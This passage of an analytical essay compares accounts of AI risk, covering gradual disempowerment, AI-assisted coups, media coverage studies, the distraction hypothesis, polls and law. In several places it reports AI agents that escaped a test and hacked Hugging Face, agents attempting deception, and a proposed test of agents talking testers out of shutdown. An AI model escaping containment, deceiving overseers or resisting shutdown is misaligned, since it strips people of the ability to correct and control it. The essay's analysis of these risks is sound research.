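3. They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
4. The people and systems they rely on have goals that fit well enough with theirs.

The two dangers disrupt different parts of the same control loop. Suppose a heating system is set to keep an office at 20 degrees. If someone cuts the power, it can't heat the office. If its thermometer reads 5 degrees too high, the heater still works but keeps the office at 15. An agent that blocks its operators' commands is like the power cut, and a chatbot that misinforms them is like the faulty thermometer.

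Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check loses some of its ability to reach correct verdicts.

A simple calculation shows why sensing matters so much. Suppose AI systems cause ten serious failures a year, and people notice and correct 90 percent of them. The number left uncorrected is

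failures × (1 − share corrected) = 10 × 0.10 = 1.

Suppose AI systems cause ten failures a year and people correct 90 percent of them, leaving one. If dependence on AI for information lowers the share corrected to 80 percent, two failures remain, so the harm doubles even though the machines are no worse. Developers would have to halve the number of failures to five to bring the remainder back to one. Two would also remain if the machines instead got worse and caused 20 failures a year, with 90 percent still corrected. If both changes happened, four would remain, because the two doublings multiply.

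The calculation also suggests that a small decline in the share of failures corrected does the most harm in careful societies. A fall from 99 to 98 percent doubles the uncorrected failures, whereas a fall from 50 to 49 percent increases them by only 2 percent. But the calculation treats all failures as equally serious, which they aren't, and assumes that dependence on AI lowers the share corrected. AI could also raise that share by reading records that no person has time to read.

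The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is evidence for both possibilities, because the model that helped people get through the transcripts could also have misled them about the contents. The persuasion trials also show that people are bad at recognising false claims from a chatbot. There is some evidence for this link, but its size is unknown because nobody has measured whether organisations correct fewer failures after they come to rely on AI.

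### Owners who need fewer accomplices

A person who wants to seize a country needs many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, technicians have to keep communications running, and officials have to process arrests. Any of them may refuse, but someone who owned obedient AI systems could do without many of them.

Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, and each has a 90 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If machines take over 15 of the jobs, the plotter needs only five people, and the chance rises to 59 percent. These numbers are invented, and people actually watch what their colleagues do before deciding. But by reducing the number of people who must obey, automation could make a coup easier even if nobody becomes more willing to join one.

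Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government can't badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its police and soldiers, since those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken this restraint. AI surveillance could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they grow. Control of what people see would add to this advantage, because people can't resist a coup they don't hear about until it is over. Officials might welcome automation because a machine that really is under control doesn't challenge its superiors on principle.

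This danger requires systems that reliably obey, which the argument for runaway AI assumes they won't. But one danger could still lead to the other. A ruler who replaces disloyal soldiers with machines removes the people who might have stopped him, and who could also have stopped the machines if they failed. He may then end up like Christiano's generals, whose orders have no effect.

AI-assisted seizure of power is mostly conjecture. xAI's edits to Grok and the Chinese rules for chatbots are good evidence that owners and governments will use their control over AI for political ends. But changing a chatbot's answers is very far from taking over a state, and nobody is known to have used obedient AI systems to seize power.

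### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose influence over institutions without a coup. Kulveit and colleagues call this *gradual disempowerment*, which happens slowly as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people. They argue that people influence institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and less visibly by doing the work, because an institution that ruined people would lose the workers it needs to survive.

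Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she earns money by doing something that others need. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 percent. If AI did the work more cheaply, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Competition would also reduce people's influence, because a company that required human approval for every decision might lose customers to one that let AI decide.

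Until recently, ideas needed people to spread them. Harmful ideas could spread, but ones that destroyed their communities tended to disappear with them. AI can now write, select and pass on ideas itself. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. Users could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models with a few lines of instructions.

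Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore its citizens. The comparison is useful but inconclusive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can apparently survive this kind of income.

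These parts of society may not keep one another in check. For instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens who used to support the state would now depend on it. If the state later stopped serving them, they would have less power to object. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

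Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but have little say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't get what they need, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Making each AI system obedient would not be enough to prevent either outcome, because every system could do exactly what its user asked while society as a whole moved in a direction that hardly anyone wanted.

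History supports the idea that governments listen more to people they need, but there is not yet comparable support for the prediction that AI will make people unnecessary across the economy, culture and the state at once. Those who make the prediction acknowledge that labour's share of American output has been remarkably stable.

### One disaster or many small ones

These slow scenarios fit what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) calls *accumulative* risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until something it could once have survived causes a collapse. The usual picture of an existential catastrophe is what she calls *decisive* risk, an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

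She compares the two in three respects:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local damage |
| How it spreads | Quickly, through nearly every part of society | Through particular sectors, whose problems then interact |
| How it develops | It accelerates in one direction | Society gradually loses its ability to recover |

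Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI has filled the media with fabrications, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who have stopped trusting the news can't work together to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

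In this scenario, the blackout has another cause, but manipulation makes recovery much harder. The attack might come from a runaway system or a human criminal. Either way, the damage depends on whether people can still agree about what has happened and what to do.

She considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but the world recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a connected civilization would fail to recover.

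### Would someone raise the alarm?

An optimist could object that an AI assistant that really served its user's interests would warn her if a new law weakened her rights or another chatbot left out an important argument. Kulveit and colleagues see some promise in this, since one remedy they propose is AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests.

This objection is strong against the claim that dependence on AI must make people worse at noticing failures, but weaker against the other links. A warning helps people notice a failure, but someone still has to intervene. A shopkeeper may know that handing more decisions to AI weakens human influence and do it anyway because her competitor has. A person can be accurately warned about a coup and have no means of stopping it. A sycophantic assistant might also leave out warnings that its user would not welcome.

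Another objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe how each problem makes the next one worse but leave out reactions that would slow the process. In his view, they treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and unions in creative industries have recently gone on strike for rules about AI.

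Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, because countries differ in their laws and institutions. The European Union, for example, may be better placed than the United States to protect workers who lose their jobs. He expects that people's anticipation of very advanced AI will cause social upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

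Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, though he overstates how much the other side ignores this. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and say that people can still intervene. They would reply that resistance works mainly because institutions need the people who resist. A strike is not much of a threat to an employer who can replace the strikers overnight. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived.

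Much therefore depends on when people object. Early on, they can still bargain with their labour, taxes and votes. Once AI has replaced most of them, they may have only their votes. Christiano also worries that popular reform movements might sense that something is wrong without knowing what to change.

### Is the idea too broad to test?

A concept that covers rogue agents, biased feeds, coups and unemployment may be too broad to be useful. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, even a truck driver who has a fatal heart attack has lost control. If almost any bad event counts as a loss of control, it is hard to see what could prove the theory wrong. Kasirzadeh faces a similar objection that nobody can track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because the real world is complex, and calls for monitoring and computer simulations. This reply defends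 the realism of her account better than its usefulness for prediction.

Chin and colleagues partly answer this by saying that one must always specify who has lost control and at what level. A company might lose control of its delivery schedule without losing control of its finances. Chin's earlier paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), also separates sudden from gradual loss of control. It compares risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI system or several cause it.

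Testing the links one at a time is probably better than testing a theory of everything that could go wrong with AI.

| Link | Evidence so far | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems persuade people for their own ends | Agents have tried deception, and models can persuade, but nobody has seen the two combine to win lasting power | Give agents a harmless chance to talk a tester out of shutting them down |
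| Dependence on AI weakens correction | Individual cases, which point both ways | Plant known errors and count how many people catch |
| Owners seize power with obedient systems | Mostly conjecture | Check in exercises whether police and military systems refuse illegal orders |
| Institutions stop answering to people they don't need | Historical parallels, but conjecture about AI | Follow whether governments that rely less on taxes from wages become less responsive |

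Kulveit and colleagues suggest other measurements, such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. These would show how much work people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. An organisation could test this by switching a system off for a day and seeing whether staff could still do the job.

Planting errors would be the cheapest of these tests. A hospital could add 100 harmless mistakes to AI-written summaries of practice cases each year and count how many its doctors found. If the number fell from 90 to 80 as they came to rely on the summaries, the share of errors they missed would have doubled. The true share might be even higher, because a system trying to hide its mistakes would presumably make them harder to find than the planted ones.

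## How each account affects public attention

A hospital will plant errors in its AI summaries to test whether staff catch them only if its managers already worry about missed errors. What they worry about depends partly on what they read and hear, and they can't worry about everything at once. The same is true of voters, journalists and lawmakers. If one account of AI danger takes up most of their attention, the risk described by the other could go without money or safeguards, even if that account is correct.

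### Agenda-setting and framing

*Agenda-setting* is the effect of news coverage on which issues people consider important. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the main issues were. The voters' ranking closely matched the amount of coverage each issue got in the news available to them. This couldn't show that the coverage came first, because editors also try to print what readers care about. But researchers later ran experiments with edited television newscasts, and extra stories about a problem made viewers rate it as more important.

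*Framing* means presenting an issue so that some causes, culprits and remedies stand out more than others. A newspaper could accurately have headlined the attack on Hugging Face either "AI agents escape test and hack company" or "OpenAI ignored alarms before its software hacked company". The first headline might lead readers to blame the machines and want stronger sandboxes, and the second might lead them to blame the company and want fines. Reporters covering the chatbot Grok could likewise write that it had malfunctioned or that xAI had rewritten its instructions.

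### Why a machine with intentions is easier to report

In a 1965 study of foreign news in Norwegian newspapers, Johan Galtung and Mari Ruge proposed a list of features that make an event more likely to become news. These include happening quickly enough to fit between two editions, having a clear meaning, being bad, and appearing to result from someone's actions. A dam may get little coverage during years of construction and a lot on the day it opens.

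People also readily see intentions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. Only one student described it purely in terms of shapes, while the rest wrote about living beings, usually people.

By these standards, a break-in by an AI agent makes a better news story than a slight shift in a chatbot's answers over two years, because a reporter has no particular day on which to write about the shift. This comparison is conjecture, since Galtung and Ruge offered much of their list as hypotheses and neither study was about AI.

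Systems that shape what people perceive are harder to report on when no one intends their effects, as when a feed changes politics by accident. Reporters had a date and a famous owner to write about when xAI changed Grok's instructions and the chatbot praised Hitler.

### What 12,385 articles were about

The scholars interviewed by Chubb and colleagues believed that threatening machines took up too much of the conversation about AI, but that study didn't count stories. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) did, using English-language articles that news outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o picked out the articles that described a negative effect of AI, summarized the effects and sorted them into seven categories. This left 12,385 articles, nearly two-thirds of them American.

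| Category | Share of US articles | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37.3% | Inequality, economic and cultural effects, pollution |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | Disinformation, targeted manipulation, cyberattacks |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | Biased answers, biased content moderation |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20.0% | Loss of control, but also weak or unreliable software |
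| Misinformation | 19.5% | False or misleading answers and content |
| Human-computer interaction | About 8%, as an average of the six countries | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human agency |

The remaining category, privacy and security, was the second least covered. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can describe several dangers.

Stories about machines escaping control did not dominate this coverage. They made up less than the 20 percent classed as system safety, since that category also includes ordinary failures. Left-leaning American outlets' stories in this category were mostly complaints about problems such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets wrote more about extinction and the loss of control over civilization.

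Coverage of the information-infrastructure account is harder to measure because Allaham and colleagues had no single category for influence on perception. A chatbot's false answers belong under misinformation, a campaign that uses a chatbot to mislead voters under misuse, biased content moderation under discrimination, and a person who lets a chatbot make her decisions under human-computer interaction. Misinformation and misuse together covered between 31.1 and 50.6 percent of American articles, depending on how many discussed both. But misuse includes cyberattacks, so this range doesn't measure the account's share.

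*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by the same three researchers, applied different categories to 16,312 articles from 27 countries. About 18.5 percent of the articles discussed using AI to deceive or manipulate, compared with 7.2 percent that discussed existential risks, including loss of control. Another 14.2 percent covered what the researchers call cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI or losing human creativity. GPT-4o's labels often differed from those of the human coders, so these figures are rougher than those for the six countries.

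These counts are the best evidence that stories about rebellious machines had not crowded everything else out of the news, at least up to October 2024. But they give a front-page story and a passing remark equal weight, and readers may remember one article about extinction better than five about biased software. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they had found for the six countries, partly because of paywalls. The counts also end almost two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

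In the American articles, politics also seems to affect how people hear about the information-infrastructure account. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government might "make AI woke" or that chatbots favoured left-wing news sources. Left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread far-right content and help conspiracy theorists make claims about voter fraud. Each side feared that the other would control what people see. Readers who learn about the danger this way may want to change who controls AI systems rather than limit what anyone in control can do.

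### The distraction hypothesis

Some critics argue that talk of extinction does harm whether or not the danger is real. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that talk of existential risk from AI reduces concern about its present harms. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender pointed to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography as dangers of AI tools already on the market. They urged people to focus on these instead of what their headline called "end-of-humanity hype". A *Nature* editorial the same year said that talk of AI destroying humanity "plays into the tech companies' agenda" and gets in the way of regulating harms AI is already causing.

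In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, O'Sullivan calls this diversion of attention "neither accidental nor benign". He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look like indispensable guardians, which helps them attract money and avoid oversight. People debating whether a future machine might kill everyone are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements software already dictates. He also thinks that money and prestige draw young researchers towards superintelligence and away from present harms.

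O'Sullivan combines a claim about companies' motives for warning about AI with a claim about how those warnings affect public attention. Either claim could be true without the other, since companies could profit from warnings that distract no one, and sincere warnings could distract people badly. A company that profits from a warning may also be right about the danger. O'Sullivan himself credits the theorists of superintelligence with clarifying questions about control and long-term risk.

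In another Noema essay, Blake Richards and three other researchers explained how the distraction might work. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish which subjects get less attention when extinction gets more. Those subjects might be football or tax policy. Or concern about extinction might get people interested in AI, and they might then read about its other harms.

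Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in one year, 10 of them on extinction and 40 on present harms. The next year it prints 300, with 60 on extinction and 90 on present harms. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 40 to 30 percent, but their number has more than doubled. Extinction coverage therefore seems to distract from present harms if we measure shares, but seems to do the opposite if we count stories.

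Some of what happened after the spring 2023 warnings about extinction from AI looks more like growing attention to AI's other harms than distraction from them. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from $114,000 under a grant made in 2021. But an advocate of the distraction hypothesis could reply that searches and grants would have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction, and testing that claim would require a comparison group.

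### Three experiments with headlines

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and their opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Three groups of participants each saw five headlines, about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various harms. Because this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would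 be, they rated likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment. The third experiment used all three measures.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a 5-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, though the evidence was weaker when participants used a 10-point scale. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. The table shows the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on those ratings.

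| What people rated about immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
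| Their impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its P value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, they could expect three or four P values below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5). They therefore adjusted the P values upwards.

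Six of the seven effects are positive, the opposite of distraction, though only one of those is significant. The exception, −0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly misses significance. In that experiment, people who had read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious, and perhaps also as more likely. Biased software may seem less terrible right after a headline about extinction. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment, but that experiment had no British participants, so a difference between the countries might explain the change.

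Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, and their results support this. In the third experiment, participants in every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd because existential harms include human extinction.

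The experiments briefly tested an effect that critics say develops over years. Participants read five headlines, once, in 2024, whereas a person who follows the news in 2026 may have read hundreds. A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, whereas a parliament has to divide limited time among bills. O'Sullivan's complaint is largely about money, careers and regulation, which could all shift away from biased software even if people stayed just as worried about it. Researchers could test his claim more closely by asking participants to divide 100 points among different dangers, so that giving more to extinction would leave less for the others.

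The categories of risk in these experiments also differ from the two accounts. The existential headlines are fairly close to the autonomous-machine account, but the immediate risks included bias and job losses as well as misinformation. Someone could care about all of these without ever having thought about who controls a chatbot's default settings. A hidden, lasting slant in what a whole country perceives would also not be an immediate risk in this sense. Critics like Hanna and Bender could even say that worrying about such a slant distracts people from wrongful arrests.

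### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

The public heard two large waves of warnings, both mainly about autonomous machines. On March 22, 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. A week later Yudkowsky called in *Time* for AI development to be shut down. Hinton left Google in May to speak about the dangers. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

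The March letter, which Harari signed, asked first whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and later whether they should risk losing control of civilization. The May statement, a single short sentence about extinction, mentioned neither. Signatories with different worries could agree on it, but anyone who read only that statement would not have learned about the danger of machine-made propaganda.

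The second wave followed the summer's disclosures about AI agents breaking into real organisations. In early September 2026, a researcher quit Anthropic and said publicly that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of this at more than 10 percent within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a post in favour of slowing AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development should be paced, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

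These warnings reached many people. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69 percent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55 percent thought a slowdown would be good. The companies' calls count somewhat against O'Sullivan's argument that fear of competitors rules out any real pause, though a company can call for a slowdown without slowing down.

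### How wording changes the answer

Several polls have asked Americans whether AI might end humanity, and the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, asked voters whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo that asked how likely various outcomes were, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports another poll about likelihood. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos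 poll that asked people to rate a list of risks.

| What people said | Share | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% of voters | October 2026 | CNA |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity" | 53% | October 2025 | Android Central |
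| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | October 2026 | The Pulse of NH |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters | May–June 2026 | Jain |
| AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity | 17% | September 2026 | The Blaze |

Depending on the poll, a journalist could write that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear extinction or that only about a sixth expect it. Most people can say that something "could" happen, or be concerned about it, without thinking it likely. The Blaze's headline that "most" people think AI could destroy humanity is true only if it counts the 26 percent who saw a "moderate" risk along with the 20 percent who saw a "significant" one and the 17 percent who were almost certain.

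People may also agree with whatever statement a pollster puts in front of them. In the Yahoo survey, 61 percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that people couldn't control it. At least 24 percent gave both answers (61 + 63 − 100). A person could perhaps reconcile them, but many respondents probably hadn't thought about them together.

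Other poll questions have little to do with extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent of adults in June were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. Their concern could be about work, children or scams. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents to a poll by The Associated Press and NORC said AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Supporters of either account could agree with that, because the phrase "human control" leaves open which humans would have control.

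### Which danger people fear more

Quinnipiac's September poll comes closest to making people choose between the two accounts. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in a YouGov survey on September 16–18. Most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

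Even weeks after news about runaway agents, more people feared the humans behind the machines than the machines themselves. That fear is not the same as fearing control over perception, since people can also use AI to build weapons or steal money. Earlier, in May, when CBS News (2026) asked what AI companies were trying to do, 78 percent said they were trying to give themselves more power. That answer is closer to the information-infrastructure account, though it doesn't specify what kind of power.

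The October ABC poll found that 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, and 62 percent a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The question about decisions covers dependence on AI, which is part of the information-infrastructure account, but it doesn't cover anyone steering those decisions. Hacking doesn't clearly belong to either account, since the hacker could be an AI agent that nobody told to attack or a criminal using a chatbot.

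Nearly twice as many people saw a high risk of losing the ability to decide as saw a high risk of extinction, but this doesn't show which danger people cared about more. Someone may think extinction is unlikely and still consider it the most important danger on the list, for the reasons Price gives.

Before the 2026 warnings, polls also showed widespread worry about AI shaping what people perceive. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 77 percent of Americans in August 2025 worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, more than the 71 percent who worried that it would put too many people out of work permanently.

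Individuals do not divide neatly between the accounts. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when The Associated Press interviewed him about its poll, and added that "people relate to that". But his greatest concern was still that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### Why the polls can't show what caused the concern

The few questions that pollsters asked both before and after the September warnings show little change in public concern about AI. In October 2026, 62 percent of voters said AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March 2026 that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. That rise came before the warnings, and when Quinnipiac asked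 the question again in September, the share was 53 percent.

The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos polls that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. But the September poll had only 1,277 respondents, which gives it a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and the August poll had its own margin of error, so the rise may be due to chance.

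The timing of the 2023 warnings fits a bit better. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. But millions of people also first used ChatGPT in those months and began to wonder what it would do to their jobs, so people who had never heard of the Center for AI Safety's statement could have become more worried too. Other surveys don't show the same pattern. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73 percent of Americans were worried about increased AI use in June 2026, only 5 points more than in 2023 (CNA, *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out*).

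A poll has no comparison group of people who missed the news. In September 2026 Americans heard warnings about extinction, but they also heard about real break-ins, job cuts, data centres near their homes and an election campaign in which AI had become an issue. Any of these could have raised concern, while good news about AI could have lowered it. If concern would otherwise have fallen by 5 points, the warnings could have raised it by 5 points and the polls would have stayed flat. Public concern may also have led to some of the warnings by encouraging company heads to speak up.

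Unlike the polls, the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi had a comparison group. They show that headlines about existential risk can slightly raise people's estimate of that risk, at least right after reading. The warnings therefore probably had some effect, but the polls don't show how much.

They may also be measuring the wrong thing, because agenda-setting concerns what people consider important rather than what they believe. In the poll Jain reports, 27 percent of voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief without giving AI that priority. Jain's headline claim that they "don't care" is too strong, since a person who names the cost of living and health care may still care about other issues, including AI. But the poll does suggest that a politician could ignore the danger without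 losing many votes.

That poll took place about three months before the September warnings, so repeating the question would show whether AI has moved up the list. To separate the effect of the warnings from other influences, researchers could show some participants a September warning, others a report on the Hugging Face attack and others a report on xAI's changes to Grok, then ask them all to name their top two issues. Waiting a month before asking would also show whether any change in priorities lasted once the headlines were gone.

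## How each account affects law and company policy

To turn a worry about AI into a rule, a lawmaker has to name a hazard, decide who is responsible, choose something to measure and set a remedy. The two accounts of AI risk suggest different choices for all four.

| | Autonomous-machine account | Information-infrastructure account |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI system exceeds its authority and people can't stop it | A system steers what many people believe |
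| Responsible party | The company that trains the model | The company that runs the service, which may use someone else's model |
| Measurement | Tests of what the model can do | Records of the settings, and data on what users saw |
| Remedy | Stronger safeguards or a delayed release | Disclosure, outside audits or limits on one owner's reach |

The autonomous-machine account is easier to write into law. A company can test a model before anyone uses it, and a regulator can ask for the results. The influence of a feed or chatbot depends on who uses it and what else they read, so investigators need data from the running service and a record of what the owner changed. Limiting an owner's reach requires competition law or rules on media ownership, which lawmakers mostly wrote for mergers and newspapers.

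The choice of measurement also determines which companies a law covers. Several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and California's threshold is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Suppose one company trains a chatbot with half that amount and 200 million people use it, while another trains a model with twice that amount and has no customers. California's law covers only the second company. That makes sense if the danger comes from what a model can do rather than from how many people it influences.

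### Three manifestos and the laws that resemble them

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) looks for links between stories about AI and government policy, starting with three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, warns that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe out humanity, and wants an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen says that technology can solve any material problem, and treats regulation as an enemy of progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants the communities that AI affects to help decide what people build, and sometimes to refuse to build it.

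Each of the three manifestos describes the future as almost fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as if more computing always meant more danger. An early order in Trump's second term treated regulation as an obstacle in a race for leadership. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes in advance, although a supposedly low-risk system can still do harm.

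Oldenburg and Papyshev would prefer governments to record the harm AI does, test policies on a small scale and give victims better ways to complain. One objection is that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. They reply that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island, but leave open whether AI is similar enough to nuclear power for the comparison to hold.

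The manifestos and laws resemble each other, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how these ideas reach policymakers. Officials may have chosen a computing threshold because they feared superintelligence, or because they needed a number they could check. The study also used only one text for each group, and none of the three is mainly concerned with control over perception.

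### Terminators at the Pentagon

Reynolds (2023) collected examples of American defence officials talking about science fiction in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". General John Shanahan told Congress that people had to believe military AI was "real and not just science fiction".

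Reynolds argues that such talk can hide duller uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies, such as software that sorts intelligence data and helps choose targets. The quotations don't show that any of the officials would have bought different weapons if James Cameron had never made the film. The officials also used science fiction for different purposes. Selva worried about handing decisions to machines, whereas Work's question suggests a reason to build them faster. In United Nations talks, American statements have presented autonomous weapons as a way to protect people, much as a reprogrammed Terminator protects a boy in the 1991 sequel.

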